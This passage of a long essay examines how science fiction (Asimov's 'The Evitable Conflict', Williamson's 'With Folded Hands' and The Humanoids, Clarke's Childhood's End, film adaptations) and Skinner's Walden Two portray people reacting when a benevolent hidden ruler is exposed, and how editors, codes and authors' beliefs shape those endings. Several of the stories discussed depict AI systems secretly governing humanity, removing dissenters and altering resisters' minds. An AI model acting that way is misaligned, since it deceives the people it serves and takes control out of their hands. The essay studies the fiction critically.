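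Calvin's argument is weaker than its place at the end of the book suggests. Someone could accept that humanity never controlled the weather and still object to a ruler. People hit by a drought could still decide among themselves how to respond. Unlike a drought, the Machines have plans for people, and they remove those who want to decide otherwise. Byerley's last words on the subject are "How horrible!", and neither he nor any other character makes this objection.

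The story is poor evidence about how managed people react, because almost none of them find out. The exposure happens in a private conversation between two old friends: Calvin, who has spent her life working on robots, and Byerley, who Calvin thinks was a robot. When Calvin later tells the book's narrator that the Machines run the world, she interrupts him after he says "Yes, but".

The secrecy is more interesting because Calvin explains it by predicting how everyone else would react. She thinks the Machines hide because people would feel unhappy and humiliated, and might fight. So although the story ends in acceptance, it implies that public exposure would go badly. Because this detail works against Asimov's case for trusting machines, he is less likely to have included it to prove his point. But the plot is a puzzle that needs a secret, and Asimov already believed that people had an irrational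 fear of robots. Calvin also admits that she is guessing.

Asimov ended the story on a quiet conversation, and Asimov Reviews, a reader's site, calls the story weak and largely uninteresting because it has no action. But Asimov disliked the menace plot, which explains why he was willing to give up the action. His choice of acceptance therefore deserves little of the extra weight that the worked example gave to writers who forgo a climax.

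Asimov's beliefs did not always decide his endings, however. In the 1976 talk he warned against assuming that the point of a story is something its author believes. When somebody asked him for the ultimate robot story, he decided that the only way to write one was to get around the Three Laws and bring back the robot that endangers its makers. He wrote "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", and indignant fans asked how he could revive a plot he had spent years denouncing. He answered that he had thought of a dramatic story and wasn't going to let his own beliefs get in the way. Without that explanation, a reader who knew only this story would have thought he feared robots, as might someone who knew his work only from the 2004 film *I, Robot*.

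### Skinner and the visitor who stays

Skinner, an American psychologist, believed that people repeat behaviour that has brought them good results. All societies use this fact, but most rely on punishment. In the summer 1999 issue of the magazine *Communities*, Paul Chance explains that Skinner thought a community could rely on praise, recognition and enjoyable activities instead, and wrote the novel *Walden Two* (1948) to show what it might look like. According to SLPL Book Challenge's *Living Walden Two* (2014), he thought such an arrangement was the only hope for survival in the atomic age. In 1969 he still described the book as a proposal for a big change rather than small repairs.

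The fictional community has about a thousand members, who work four hours a day and have no crime or alcoholism. Six Planners make policy, and managers run each kind of work. Their control is nearly invisible because they arrange conditions so that people want to behave well, and they seldom need to give orders. The founder, Frazier, shows a group of visitors around. One of them, a philosopher named Castle, accuses him of despotism and leaves unconvinced. The narrator, a psychology professor named Burris, starts for home but changes his mind and walks back to join.

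Skinner wrote both sides of every argument between Frazier and Castle, and he gave the narrator, Burris, a name close to his own first name, Burrhus. He also began the story after the difficult work of founding the community was done. As Chance points out, the novel doesn't explain how the first residents agreed on rules, trained teachers or attracted suitable people. Burris therefore judges an already working community from a guided tour led by Frazier, its designer.

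Unlike the clerk, Burris learns how the community operates before anyone there has managed him, and he can go home, so his decision to join is closer to consent than to forgiveness. At most, it suggests that an academic psychologist might choose this life after hearing the case for it.

Real readers were less easily persuaded. Perlego's *Introduction to B. F. Skinner* reports that many of them could not tell the community from those of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Brave New World*. *Life* magazine called it a travesty of the good life, and the critic Joseph Wood Krutch compared its members to the contented inmates of an institution. These readers had seen the same happy people as Burris, but the happiness made the community seem worse to them. However, reviewers risk nothing by condemning a community in print, so their criticism doesn't show what they would have done if they had lived there.

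*Living Walden Two* (Kuhlmann, 2005) counts about three dozen communities that the novel *Walden Two* inspired in the 1960s and 1970s, and draws on interviews with founders and other leading members. Many of these communities never got beyond planning. According to the bookseller Woodslane's description of the book, a recurrent reason was that nearly everyone wanted to be one of the "gentle guides" but strongly resisted being guided.

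Most of the communities that did start failed. In *Skinner's Utopia*, a review of Kuhlmann's book in The Wilson Quarterly, James Gilbert writes that the survivors succeeded almost in proportion to how far they had moved from the novel. He also reports Kuhlmann's criticism that Skinner never dealt with the undemocratic nature of his planning system. The guest editors of *Communities*, who included Kuhlmann, wrote that the short-lived attempts often left people discouraged and embittered about behaviourism, Skinner's approach to psychology.

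Twin Oaks, founded in Virginia in the late 1960s, lasted longest of the communities Gilbert discusses. He takes its history to suggest that the behaviourist schooling and the elaborate system of work credits were unworkable. The 1999 editors agreed that Twin Oaks had long ago dropped its focus on *Walden Two*, but said that its systems of labour and government still showed Skinner's influence and that other communities had often copied them. The two accounts are compatible if the members kept the administrative systems but gave up trying to shape behaviour with them.

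A profitable hammock business helped Twin Oaks survive, and so, in Kuhlmann's account, did a constant turnover of members. New people arrived enthusiastic, and discontent never had time to become entrenched. People who disliked the place apparently usually left, a reaction novelists rarely write about at length. In the novel, by contrast, a visitor turns back at the last moment to stay.

Los Horcones, a community in Mexico that dates from 1973, is the main exception. Its members kept studying and applying behavioural science, and Chance found a working village there. Kuhlmann credits strong, charismatic leadership. Her evidence is incomplete because, by her own account, the residents stopped communicating with her over her hostility to behaviourism. Sunflower House, a student co-operative in Kansas, was also still using its behavioural system after thirty years.

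The communities founded by Skinner's admirers provide evidence that his novel cannot, because he had no say in how their members behaved. They suggest that open, well-meant guidance meets a lot of friction, and that people more often deal with it by quarrelling, adapting the rules or moving out than by overthrowing anyone. But the members' resistance to guidance doesn't show that everyone would resist it. People who found communes may dislike authority more than their neighbours do, and people who admire a novel about planners may want to be planners. Small communities also fail for other reasons, such as money. And no exposure took place, since everyone had read the book before joining.

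### Williamson and the crib

Williamson reached the opposite conviction. In his 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands", small black robots called humanoids arrive in an American town and offer their services for free. Their purpose is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over as bank tellers and police officers, and soon forbid any activity that might injure anybody. Underhill, who sold simpler robots until the humanoids drove him out of business, discovers that his lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids and has been running from them ever since. The two men try to destroy the humanoids' distant headquarters with a beam and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up happy. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

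In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson named the atomic bomb as the story's first source. He said the story grew out of a general feeling that well-intended inventions might turn out disastrously, and the theme in his notes was that a perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive. He recognised a second source only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the Mexican mountains, where his mother feared scorpions, kidnappers, bears and mountain lions. His father built him a crib, and she apparently kept him in it long after he needed to crawl. He said the crib became "a psychological prison" and left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection.

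This testimony is unusually relevant because it comes from someone who was managed for his own good, but it is also shaky. Nobody remembers much from before the age of three, and Williamson was reconstructing the feelings behind a story almost forty years after he wrote it. He had spent two years in psychoanalysis by then and still called himself a Freudian, so he was used to looking for explanations in early childhood. A crib is also not secret, so his memory of one is not a memory of discovering hidden control.

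Williamson's reported feelings were also milder than the plot he made from them, in which characters try to blow up a planet. He felt frustrated by people he "couldn't hate" because he loved them, and someone in that position can neither rebel nor be content. The story has little room for this mixed feeling, because Underhill has no reason to love the humanoids as he might love a mother.

His working method explains part of the change. He told McCaffery that he starts with an abstract idea, then looks for characters and events to express it, and that he needs to know the ending while he works. He also remarked that a science fiction writer may choose the least probable event instead of the most probable, simply because it is unexpected. By his own account, then, he worked like the advertiser who writes the conclusion first. His theme was that perfect protection is unbearable, so the plot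 had to show that.

In Williamson's story, the humanoids operate on unhappy people until they are happy. A contented citizen is therefore no evidence in the rulers' favour, since readers can attribute any acceptance to the surgery. Williamson thus excluded the one outcome that could have counted against his theme, in which people who know what the humanoids are doing and could refuse them decide that life is better this way. The men who do resist are a ruined competitor and a guilty inventor, who would have strong motives to resist whatever most people felt.

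In the interview, Williamson also said that China, where children learn early to sacrifice everything for the state or party, seemed to be working relatively well. He suspected that the future would look like this, and regretted it because he valued individual freedom. So the author of one of the best-known warnings against benevolent control thought people could probably be brought up to accept it. His story shows how much he disliked that prospect and wished people would rise up, not that he expected them to.

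### Clarke and the disowned opinions

*Childhood's End* (1953), which Clarke expanded from a 1950 magazine story, began with a notice that Head Butler's *Childhood's End* quotes in full: "The opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author." The notice does not specify which opinions, but the most likely one is the book's view of space travel. LitCharts' *Childhood's End* notes that Clarke's other work mostly shares the optimism of his time about humanity reaching the stars, and that this novel reverses it. It is harder to tell how Clarke thought people would treat a benevolent ruler.

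In *Childhood's End*, alien ships appear over the world's cities. The Overlords, under a supervisor named Karellen, end war and poverty. Humanity accepts this "with little rebellion", according to the jacket text that Biblio's *Childhood's End* reproduces. People know that the Overlords rule but have never seen one. Karellen refuses to appear for fifty years, and when he does, he has the horns, wings and barbed tail of the Devil. By then most people have grown up in peace and prosperity under his government, and they soon get used to him.

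The Overlords have kept back a second, much worse secret. They are looking after humanity until its children change into something else and join a vast cosmic mind. The parents learn this when the change has begun and nobody can stop it. The colonists of New Athens, who had settled on an island to keep human creativity alive, set off an atomic bomb and die together. The children leave, and the Earth is destroyed.

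Clarke's story strongly favors acceptance. The Overlords bring obvious benefits, nobody has the means to fight them, and they delay the first exposure until it no longer matters. The delay suggests a hypothesis that people who would reject a ruler at first sight will tolerate the same ruler after two generations of good government. Researchers could look for this effect in real cases by comparing early exposures with late ones. Like the Machines' secrecy, the delay makes sense only if the ruler expects trouble, although hiding the Overlords' faces also creates suspense.

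The acceptance itself deserves little extra weight, because it comes in the middle of the book and Clarke did not have to give up a climax to write it. His climax is the end of the world, which needs a calm, prosperous humanity whose children can be taken from it. He could have written the middle of the novel this way with almost any belief about people.

The notice does not help much either. If it covers Clarke's view of how people would behave, the book is not evidence of what he thought about that. If it covers only space travel, he may have believed everything he wrote about how people receive the Overlords. Either way, a reader who wanted to use Clarke's opinion as evidence would have to find it outside the novel.

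### When a conviction rests on observation

If an author formed a conviction by watching people, it still counts as weak evidence about them, even if it decided the story's ending in advance. So it matters where Asimov, Skinner and Williamson got their convictions.

Here, a conviction counts as based on observation if the author would have believed something else had people behaved differently. Asimov's dislike of the menace plot fails this test, because it came from reading too many stories with the same ending. He would have been just as bored with those stories if real people had been eager for computers to govern them.

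Another of Asimov's convictions did respond to events. In 1938 he and the science fiction fan Donald Wollheim debated whether the Earth should surrender to an invading superior civilisation, and Asimov said that people should fight to the death. In Ingersoll's transcript, he explains that it was the year of the Munich agreement, that surrender meant surrender to the Nazis, and that he was Jewish. Once nuclear weapons could kill everybody, he no longer thought that the whole human race should die before giving in, because a defeated people might win in some later generation. He said that he might give different answers at different times in his life. His belief depended on evidence about what conquerors do to people. That evidence bears on whether people should resist, but it doesn't show whether most of them would.

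He came closer to that question when he wrote about real technologies. A second Aberystwyth University page quotes his claim that a larger share of the population demanded the abandonment of the fission bomb than of any earlier advance. He added that people then became readier to oppose other things, such as breeder reactors and certain genetic experiments, but that none of these had been given up. If he was right, a large part of the public protested and then went on living with what it had protested against. Stories seldom show this kind of reaction, which falls between revolt and acceptance, though the public was responding to open dangers rather than a secret kindness.

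Skinner had better evidence than any of the other authors, since his convictions came from experiments. Those experiments showed that rewards change behaviour, so he could fairly rely on them when describing how the members of Walden Two come to behave well. But they did not show how people respond when they learn that somebody has arranged the rewards, so his expertise does not extend to the part of the novel that bears on exposure.

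The example of Williamson's crib passes the test in one respect, since a boy who had enjoyed being confined would presumably have grown up with a different view of protection. But this is only one childhood, and his mother's fears shaped his memory of it.

The atomic bomb influenced at least two of these writers in opposite directions. Skinner concluded that people needed planners to survive, and Williamson that well-meant inventions could ruin them. They could disagree without either being wrong about the bomb, because the bomb was evidence of how dangerous the world was, but not of how people would react to being managed. Each man answered that question according to what he already valued.

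A writer's well-founded conviction could be evidence about how people would react. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 in 100 writers would come to believe that people accept wise managers if most people really did, and 20 in 100 would believe it if most people would revolt. Learning that a particular writer believes this would then lower an undecided reader's confidence that most people would revolt from 50% to 40%, as much as one acceptance did in the worked example. A belief that came from boredom with a plot would be about equally common either way, so it should not change the reader's confidence.

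Once a reader knows what an author believes, stories written to prove it add almost no evidence about how people behave. Asimov said he wrote dozens of robot stories to show that nobody need fear robots. Together they amount to roughly one person's opinion, so reading all of them should change a reader's mind no more than one honest interview with him would.

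## How editors, codes and adaptations change the ending

After an author chooses between revolt and acceptance, an editor may refuse the story or ask for a different ending. An industry code may forbid the ending, and a film studio may buy the story decades later and write a new ending. The people making these decisions need not have any opinion about how real people would react, yet their decisions affect which ending the audience sees.

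How much editors, codes and adaptations damage the evidence depends on how they interfere. The worked example started from published stories. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that 60% of authors' drafts would show a revolt if most real people would revolt, and 40% would if most real people would not. Suppose also that all the other drafts show acceptance, and that editors dislike acceptance.

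If editors have half the acceptances changed to revolts, the published figures become the 80% and 70% of the worked example. A revolt in a draft would raise an undecided reader's belief that most people would revolt from 50% to 60%. A revolt in print raises it only to 53%, because the reader can't tell authors who chose the revolt from authors who gave way to an editor. An acceptance in print still lowers the belief to 40%, as it would in a draft, because editors halve the share of acceptances whether or not most people would revolt.

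Editors mislead readers less by rejecting stories than by having them rewritten. If editors reject half the stories in which people accept the ruler and ask for no changes, revolts make up 75% of published stories when most people would revolt and 57% when most would not. Reading a published revolt then still raises the belief that most people would revolt from 50% to 57%.

| What happens to the drafts | Share of revolts in print, if most people would revolt and if they would not | Belief after one printed revolt | Belief after one printed acceptance |
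|---|---|---|---|
| Editors print them all unchanged | 60% and 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Editors refuse half the acceptances | 75% and 57% | 57% | 37% |
| Authors turn half the acceptances into revolts | 80% and 70% | 53% | 40% |
| A code requires every story to end in revolt | 100% and 100% | 50% | none in print |

### What Campbell bought and sent back

John W. Campbell edited the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* from the late 1930s, and Williamson thought he dominated the field until about 1950. Williamson told McCaffery that Campbell wrote long letters of criticism with specific suggestions and wanted fiction with a generally positive attitude to technology. Hugo Gernsback, who bought Williamson's first stories, never suggested how to improve one, so he could influence a story only by refusing it.

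Despite that attitude, Campbell did not insist on a human victory in every story. He bought "With Folded Hands", in which perfect robots smother the human race. Williamson had written it without consulting him. In June 1950 Campbell also printed "The Evitable Conflict", in which two people learn how far the Machines' control extends and do nothing about it.

In *The Early Asimov* (1972), Asimov recalls a narrower preference. Campbell liked stories in which humans prove superior to other intelligent species, even more advanced ones. This made Asimov uncomfortable while the Nazis were preaching racial superiority, and he avoided the argument by setting his *Foundation* stories in a galaxy with only humans. Campbell's preference was about aliens, which may be why it did not rule out Machines that humans had built.

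Campbell refused Clarke's "Guardian Angel", the magazine story behind *Childhood's End*. Clarke's agent then had James Blish write a new ending, and a different magazine published that version in 1950. Editors refuse stories for many reasons, so this refusal doesn't prove that Campbell objected to people living contentedly under wise aliens. But authors who knew his tastes might not have sent him such stories, or might have decided not to write them, and nobody can count the unwritten ones.

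Campbell pushed for a harsher ending to Tom Godwin's "The Cold Equations", which *Astounding* published in August 1954. A girl named Marilyn hides aboard a small emergency ship that carries only enough fuel to land its pilot, Barton. In Godwin's original version, Barton finds a way to keep her alive, but Campbell wanted her to die. In a letter quoted in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Campbell says he sent the story back six times because Godwin could not accept the "underlying honest answer" to his own idea. The writer Joseph Green, recalling five days he spent with Campbell, put the number at three. Godwin gave in, and in the published story Barton ejects the girl into space.

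The new ending helped make the story famous. The story drew more letters than anything the magazine had printed before, Malzberg reports in his *Preface* to a volume of Godwin's fiction, and critics were still arguing about it in the late 1990s. The writer A. J. Budrys joked that it was Godwin's best short story and that Godwin didn't write it. Malzberg rejects this, and so did Campbell, who said Godwin wrote every word. But the ending isn't evidence of what Godwin believed, since he had wanted to save her.

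Campbell's word "honest" is open to question. The girl has to die because the ship carries too little fuel, but Godwin decided how much fuel it carried. Similarly, once an author has made a ruler invincible, an editor can fairly insist that the revolt must fail, but the reader learns only that the story is consistent. "The Cold Equations" has no hidden ruler, so it is relevant to exposure only because it shows that Campbell, the best-known editor in the field, was willing to remove a hopeful ending as well as add one.

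### The disputed ending of *The Humanoids*

Campbell also wanted a sequel to "With Folded Hands". Williamson wrote one, although he felt that the original "said the same thing more effectively", as he told Tibbetts in 1983, in *Wonder's Child*. Campbell suggested that he look into the work of Joseph Rhine, who was studying telepathy and similar powers at Duke University. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was half persuaded for a few days. *Astounding* ran the result as a three-part serial, "...And Searching Mind", from March 1948, and it appeared as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949.

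Accounts of how Williamson's *The Humanoids* ends contradict one another. McCaffery asked Williamson about the robots' defeat by psychic powers, and some summaries also say this happens. Others say the robots alter the hero until he accepts them, and the plot supports this version.

The hero, Clay Forester, is a physicist who runs a secret weapons project on a distant planet. A band of outcasts with psychic powers warns him that the humanoids have already infiltrated it. When the machines announce themselves, the president's trusted military aide turns out to be a humanoid. The humanoids remove the threat of war, impose the same bans as in the novelette, and give Forester's bored wife a drug that leaves her childishly content. Forester joins the outcasts, who plan to teleport to the humanoids' home planet and change their instructions.

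The rebels want a modest change. Under the wording quoted in *The Humanoids*, Monsen's (2007) review for a libertarian newsletter, the humanoids could no longer serve people except at their command or restrain them against their will. The rebels would keep the machines but require consent, which is closer to bargaining than to smashing a control room.

They fail. The humanoids develop psychic technology of their own with help from Frank Ironsmith, a mathematician who has been at ease with them from the beginning, and then alter Forester's mind against his will. He wakes thirty years later, cured of his hostility, and no longer sees any reason to resist.

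Williamson's own account fits this. He agreed with McCaffery that Campbell "came up with the idea of that conclusion", but he described an ending in which the humanoids win. He had meant them to learn the psychic powers and use them to brainwash humanity, and the ending to be a tragedy told by people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He had also agreed with Tibbetts that the machines meant to extend their rule to other galaxies. Campbell's intention is less clear. He may have suggested psychic powers to give the human characters a weapon that could work, but Williamson doesn't say that Campbell asked for a human victory, and the published book doesn't contain one.

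Readers could not agree on what they had read. Williamson said that the novel received reviews in about fifty newspapers and that no two reviewers read the ending in the same way. Later readers are still divided:

- Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a notice of a 1996 reissue, finds the novel more hopeful than the novelette.
- Monsen finds a "depressing ambiguity" and compares it to the endings of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*.
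- The reviewer in Worlds Without End's *The Humanoids* allows two readings, in which Forester either wakes up to the fact that his hatred was delusional or has simply lost his mind to the machines.
- Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoids by Jack Williamson* stresses that the robots do not come across as evil at all.

The ending is ambiguous because a man whose brain the humanoids have altered describes his own happiness, and the book offers no unaltered witness who could confirm or deny it. Williamson told Tibbetts that ambiguity "is not really bad", but told McCaffery that the ending was ambiguous and unsatisfactory. In 1980 he tried an alternative in another sequel, *The Humanoid Touch*. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoid Touch by Jack Williamson*, it has "another ambiguously happy ending", and one of the machines argues that democracies are suicidal.

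This makes reactions in stories hard to count. A researcher who goes by the plot would record *The Humanoids* as a revolt, since Forester spends most of the book fighting, while one who goes by the last chapter would record an acceptance. Recording a revolt would make a reader slightly more confident that most people would revolt, and recording an acceptance would make the reader less confident. Neither is right, because Forester's acceptance is the result of an operation. Ironsmith is the only prominent character who accepts the humanoids freely, but they impose none of their restrictions on him, so he shows only how someone behaves when the rulers leave him alone. Researchers would need to set rules for such cases before they began, and have at least two people classify each story independently.

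Tor Publishing Group's description of *The Humanoids* features a hidden group of rebels who alone can hold back the humanoids, so someone who remembers the blurb better than the book will remember a revolt.

### Endings that a code prescribed

Campbell had to persuade his authors, but the American comics industry wrote its requirements down. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's *Seduction of the Innocent* and hearings in the US Senate raised fears that comics were turning children into delinquents. That October, the publishers' association adopted a code. Publishers sent their pages to a review office before printing, and many distributors would not carry a comic without its seal.

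One of the rules required that "in every instance good shall triumph over evil" and that the criminal be punished. Another prohibited portraying police, judges, government officials or respected institutions in a way that would "create disrespect for established authority".

These rules nearly settle how a story about an exposed ruler must end. If the ruler is a lawful government that has been arranging citizens' lives out of kindness, a justified revolt would invite disrespect for authority, so the safer ending is for the citizens to forgive it. If the ruler is a mad scientist or an alien impostor, good must triumph, so the revolt has to succeed. An ending like that of "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", where a wrong continues and a few people leave, would break the rule that good must triumph. The citizens' reaction therefore depends on whether the ruler counts as an authority or a criminal,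 so neither ending is evidence of how real people would react.

The reviewers could also go beyond the written rules. EC Comics wanted to reprint "Judgment Day", a science fiction story in which a human inspector refuses a planet of robots membership of a galactic republic because its orange robots discriminate against its blue ones. In the last panel he takes off his helmet, and the reader sees that he is black. According to EC's editor Al Feldstein, the code's administrator, Charles Murphy, objected to the inspector being black, though no rule prohibited it. The publisher, William Gaines, threatened to tell the press and printed the story unchanged in an issue dated early 1956. Someone who compared only the code and the published comic would not learn that the ending had been challenged.

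In 1971 the association relaxed the rule on authority. Stories could now show officials committing crimes, provided that they treated the case as exceptional and the culprit was punished under the law. The revised rule allows a story in which citizens expose one bad manager, but it still hinders one in which the whole benevolent system is at fault.

Codes of this kind discourage endings that favour revolt when their enforcers answer to a government. In 2022 the Chinese service Tencent Video streamed a version of the film *Fight Club* without the closing scene, in which buildings full of credit records blow up. A caption said instead that the police had worked out the plan and arrested the criminals. After viewers mocked the change, the service restored most of the missing footage. The film has no benevolent ruler, but the case shows that not every filter favours rebels.

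### Two stories and their films

Adapters have the most freedom to change a story, because they can keep its premise and replace everything else. But many stories are never adapted. The makers of *Star Trek* bought "With Folded Hands", and Williamson worked for a long time on a script with the writer A. E. van Vogt. He told McCaffery that the series' creator, Gene Roddenberry, liked the last version but somebody at the network turned it down. In November 1967 the series broadcast "I, Mudd", in which androids plan to control humanity by serving it, and the crew defeats them by confusing them with nonsense. Williamson blamed the rejection of his script on the difficulty of writing for television from a small town in New Mexico, without knowing which effects the producers could create. He did not suggest that the network would accept benevolent robots only if they lost.

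Two stories that did reach the cinema seem to change from acceptance to revolt on screen. One is "The Evitable Conflict". The film closest to it is *I, Robot* (2004), directed by Alex Proyas, in which a computer named VIKI controls a new generation of household robots. Like Asimov's Machines, VIKI puts humanity as a whole ahead of individuals, but it orders robots to confine people to their homes and accepts that some will die. Crowds fight the robots in the streets, while a detective named Spooner, a Susan Calvin much younger than in the story, and a robot that can disobey orders destroy the computer.

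The film changes the ruler as well as the reaction. Nearly anyone might fight a machine that is killing the neighbours, including people who would have put up with losing an iodine plant. The film also gives Spooner a grudge against robots, because one saved him from drowning and left a twelve-year-old girl to die when his chances were better. The script began as *Hardwired*, a separate robot mystery by Jeff Vintar, and the studio later attached Asimov's title, laws and characters to it. The film is credited only as suggested by Asimov's book. The battle was therefore not a deliberate replacement for the quiet conversation in Asimov's story.

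The other pair starts from Philip K. Dick's "Adjustment Team" (1954). Ed Fletcher, an office worker, arrives late one morning because a dog failed to bark on time. He finds his workplace turned to grey ash while a secret team alters the building and the people in it. He flees, and the team brings him before its head, the Old Man, who explains that the changes will set off events that ease tension between nations. The Old Man lets Ed go if he promises to tell nobody. Ed's wife catches him in a lie and demands the truth. He is about to tell her when a vacuum cleaner salesman, sent by the team, rings the bell, and Ed whispers his thanks.

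In *The Adjustment Bureau* (2011), written and directed by George Nolfi, the man who walks in on the team is David Norris, a politician. The agents tell him that he must never again see Elise, a dancer he has just met, because their Chairman's plan keeps the two apart. One official defends the system by saying that whenever the Bureau left people to themselves, they produced disasters such as the Dark Ages and two world wars. Norris defies the agents for years, and he and Elise finally run from them through a maze of magic doors. On a rooftop they learn that the Chairman, impressed, has rewritten the plan to let them stay together.

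The couple defy the Bureau but don't overthrow it. At the end it still runs the world, and they have won an exemption from one of its decisions. This is a little like a real person complaining to a hidden manager and getting a ruling reversed, though without the chase. So between versions, one story's ending changes from acceptance to revolt, and the other's changes from grateful silence to resistance that ends in a settlement.

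| Version | What the ruler does | Who finds out | How they react |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Eases opponents out of their posts | Two old friends | One is horrified, the other approves, and neither acts |
| *I, Robot* | Confines people and kills some who resist | Everyone in the city | Crowds fight, and three heroes destroy the computer |
| "Adjustment Team" | Secretly alters people and places | One office worker | He keeps the secret and gives thanks |
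| *The Adjustment Bureau* | Does the same, and separates a couple | The man, and later the woman | They resist until the ruler gives way |

These two pairs are poor evidence that film-makers in general prefer revolt. More than half a century separates each story from its film, so the change could come from the period as easily as from the medium. A feature film with a star also has to fill about a hundred minutes, which a conversation between two old friends would not. Both stories end in acceptance, so any change to the reaction had to be a change away from acceptance. A fair test would include stories that end in revolt and check how often their adaptations soften the revolt. Even if adapters changed such endings at random, half the time, there would be a one in four chance that both films changed them.

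In a third pair, the reason for the change is clearer. In George Orwell's *Animal Farm* (1945), the pigs claim to run the farm for everyone's benefit, and at the end the other animals look through a window and can no longer tell pigs from men. In the British animated film of 1954, the animals storm the farmhouse and overthrow the pigs. The US Central Intelligence Agency had secretly paid for the film and wanted an ending that would encourage resistance to communism. The pigs are exploiters by then, so this isn't a case of a benevolent ruler. But the book and film are only nine years apart, and we know the new ending reflects what the film's backers hoped people would do.

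### What readers expect of science fiction

Editors and studios often justify such changes by saying that readers of the genre want them. Experiments have tested a few of the assumptions behind this claim, but none has looked at exposed rulers.

In *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* (2014), Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada studied readers' reluctance to accept, even inside a story, that something they condemn is morally right. Readers accepted deviant morals more readily in a story framed as an Aztec myth than in one framed as a police procedural. If science fiction has a similar effect, readers may cheer when the clerk wrecks the computer that feeds a city, though they would call her a criminal if she did it in a realistic novel about a water company. The genre would then make her revolt seem right, but the study did not test whether genre also makes readers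 find a character's actions more likely.

Chris Gavaler and Dan Johnson gave about 150 readers a passage of roughly a thousand words in either a realist or a science fiction version, according to Fenton-Hathaway. The versions were nearly identical apart from words that set the scene, such as "airlock" for "door" and "space station mess hall" for "diner". Readers of the science fiction version rated it lower in quality, and they scored lower on comprehension and on working out what the characters were thinking and feeling. Gavaler's explanation was that they expected a simpler story and so read less carefully.

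The finding suggests that readers could miss a mixed reaction to an exposed ruler. Someone who expects a simple story may take Byerley's horror at the end of "The Evitable Conflict" for plain acceptance, or Forester's altered mind for a change of heart. People might read a realist novel with the same reactions more carefully. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, since it measured understanding of a single short passage, not an ending. Commenters on Gavaler's blog objected that an airlock does not make a story science fiction, and readers who noticed that the futuristic words did not affect the plot might reasonably have thought the passage badly written.

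The follow-up, *The Literary Genre Effect* (2018), weakens the result further. Gavaler and Johnson changed a single word to turn a realist text into science fiction, and found that the properties of the text outweighed readers' expectations in judgments of literary quality. Good writing therefore seems able to overcome much of any prejudice readers have against the genre, and an editor who simplifies a character's reaction because science fiction readers expect simplicity may be misjudging them.

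Researchers could easily test this directly. They could write one account of a clerk who discovers that somebody has secretly arranged her life for her benefit. Half the readers would get a version in which a city computer did the arranging, and the other half a version in which a municipal welfare office did. Each reader would predict what the clerk will do next in the story and what a neighbour of theirs would do in her place. If readers predict sabotage for the clerk and a letter of complaint for the neighbour, then editors who ask for revolts are giving readers what they expect from a story, even though those readers expect real people to react more mildly.

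## How well authors predict what people would do

Suppose a novelist writes the clerk's story with no editor, no need for a climax and no point to argue. She only wants to show accurately what people would do if they learned that a computer had arranged their lives. Her ending is still one person's prediction about other people, so its value as evidence depends on how accurate such predictions are.

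### What checks a novelist's psychology

In "Creativity and the Insight that Literature Brings," Currie asks whether anything about how great literature is written should make it reliably right about the mind. Paul and Kaufman (2014) explain in *The Philosophy of Creativity*, which includes the chapter, that he finds grounds for doubt in both the institutions of literature and the psychology of creative writers.

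The argument about institutions is the stronger of the two. Engineers eventually find out when their calculations are wrong, while a novel may win a prize even if its psychology is wrong. Gover's review of the volume, *The Philosophy of Creativity*, quotes Currie's tentative conclusion that literature has "no significant institutional constraints" that push it towards truthfulness or test what it produces. Currie adds in his later book that authors seldom need to fear that anyone will work out their views on love precisely enough to refute them.

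Critics cannot test these predictions either. Samuel Johnson praised Shakespeare for showing human nature not only as it is but as it would be in "trials, to which it cannot be exposed". Currie replies in *Cracks in the glass* that Johnson was in no position to know this. A critic who calls the clerk's revolt true to life is making the same kind of claim, because nobody has lived under a computer that rules in secret.

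Currie compares the novelist to a ski instructor who has no film of a champion, only an animated cartoon. The cartoon shows what its maker thinks skiers do, or what would look good, rather than what a skier did. It may be elegant and detailed, but a sensible pupil would want to know where the detail came from.

Cowen's answer, from the first section, was that readers check characters against their own sense of people. Currie doubts that readers are careful enough. He cites an experiment in which Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people an account of a crime and asked them to recommend a sentence. The account included false details that made the crime seem worse, printed in red and clearly identified as false. Readers who had to search for digits at the same time still tended to recommend longer sentences than people who had never seen those details. Currie follows the cognitive scientist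 Dan Sperber in explaining this by vigilance against false information, which takes effort and which people tend to save for matters that affect them personally. Fiction seldom does, so readers are less vigilant, and strong emotion makes them more likely to accept the content. Currie also suggests that a difficult prose style may distract readers as the digits did, though he has no experiment to show it.

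His argument about the psychology of writers is weaker. He told Imperfect Cognitions (2014), a philosophy blog, that some evidence links high creativity to psychoticism and bipolar disorder. If so, the feelings of unusually creative writers may be a poor guide to how most people would feel. But he also said that much of this research studies people who are dead or past their creative years, and relies heavily on hearsay. An unusual mind might also lead a writer to observe other people more closely.

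Currie's argument matters more for harder predictions. He accepts that ordinary understanding of people works well in simple cases, such as guessing why a man carrying a petrol can is walking away from a car. He doubts novelists only on the subtlest mental processes, which he thinks they understand no better than anyone else. A reaction to an exposed ruler is not especially subtle, but it is unfamiliar, and ordinary understanding comes from familiar situations.

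According to OnFiction (2011), a blog on the psychology of fiction, he used a laboratory study to show that people misunderstand their own motives. In the study, people holding a hot cup of coffee judged others to have warmer personalities. Later teams repeated the experiment with larger samples and did not find the effect. The lack of checks on novelists doesn't depend on this study, but psychologists' findings need checking too.

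### Do people who know fiction read minds better?

Even without outside checks, writers might be unusually good at understanding people because they spend their lives imagining them, but most of the relevant experiments tested readers. *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (Kidd and Castano, 2013) reports five experiments in which people read short texts and then took tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. In the main test, participants look at photographs of actors' eyes and choose which of several words best describes each person's state of mind. People who had read literary fiction scored higher than those who had read nonfiction, popular fiction or nothing.

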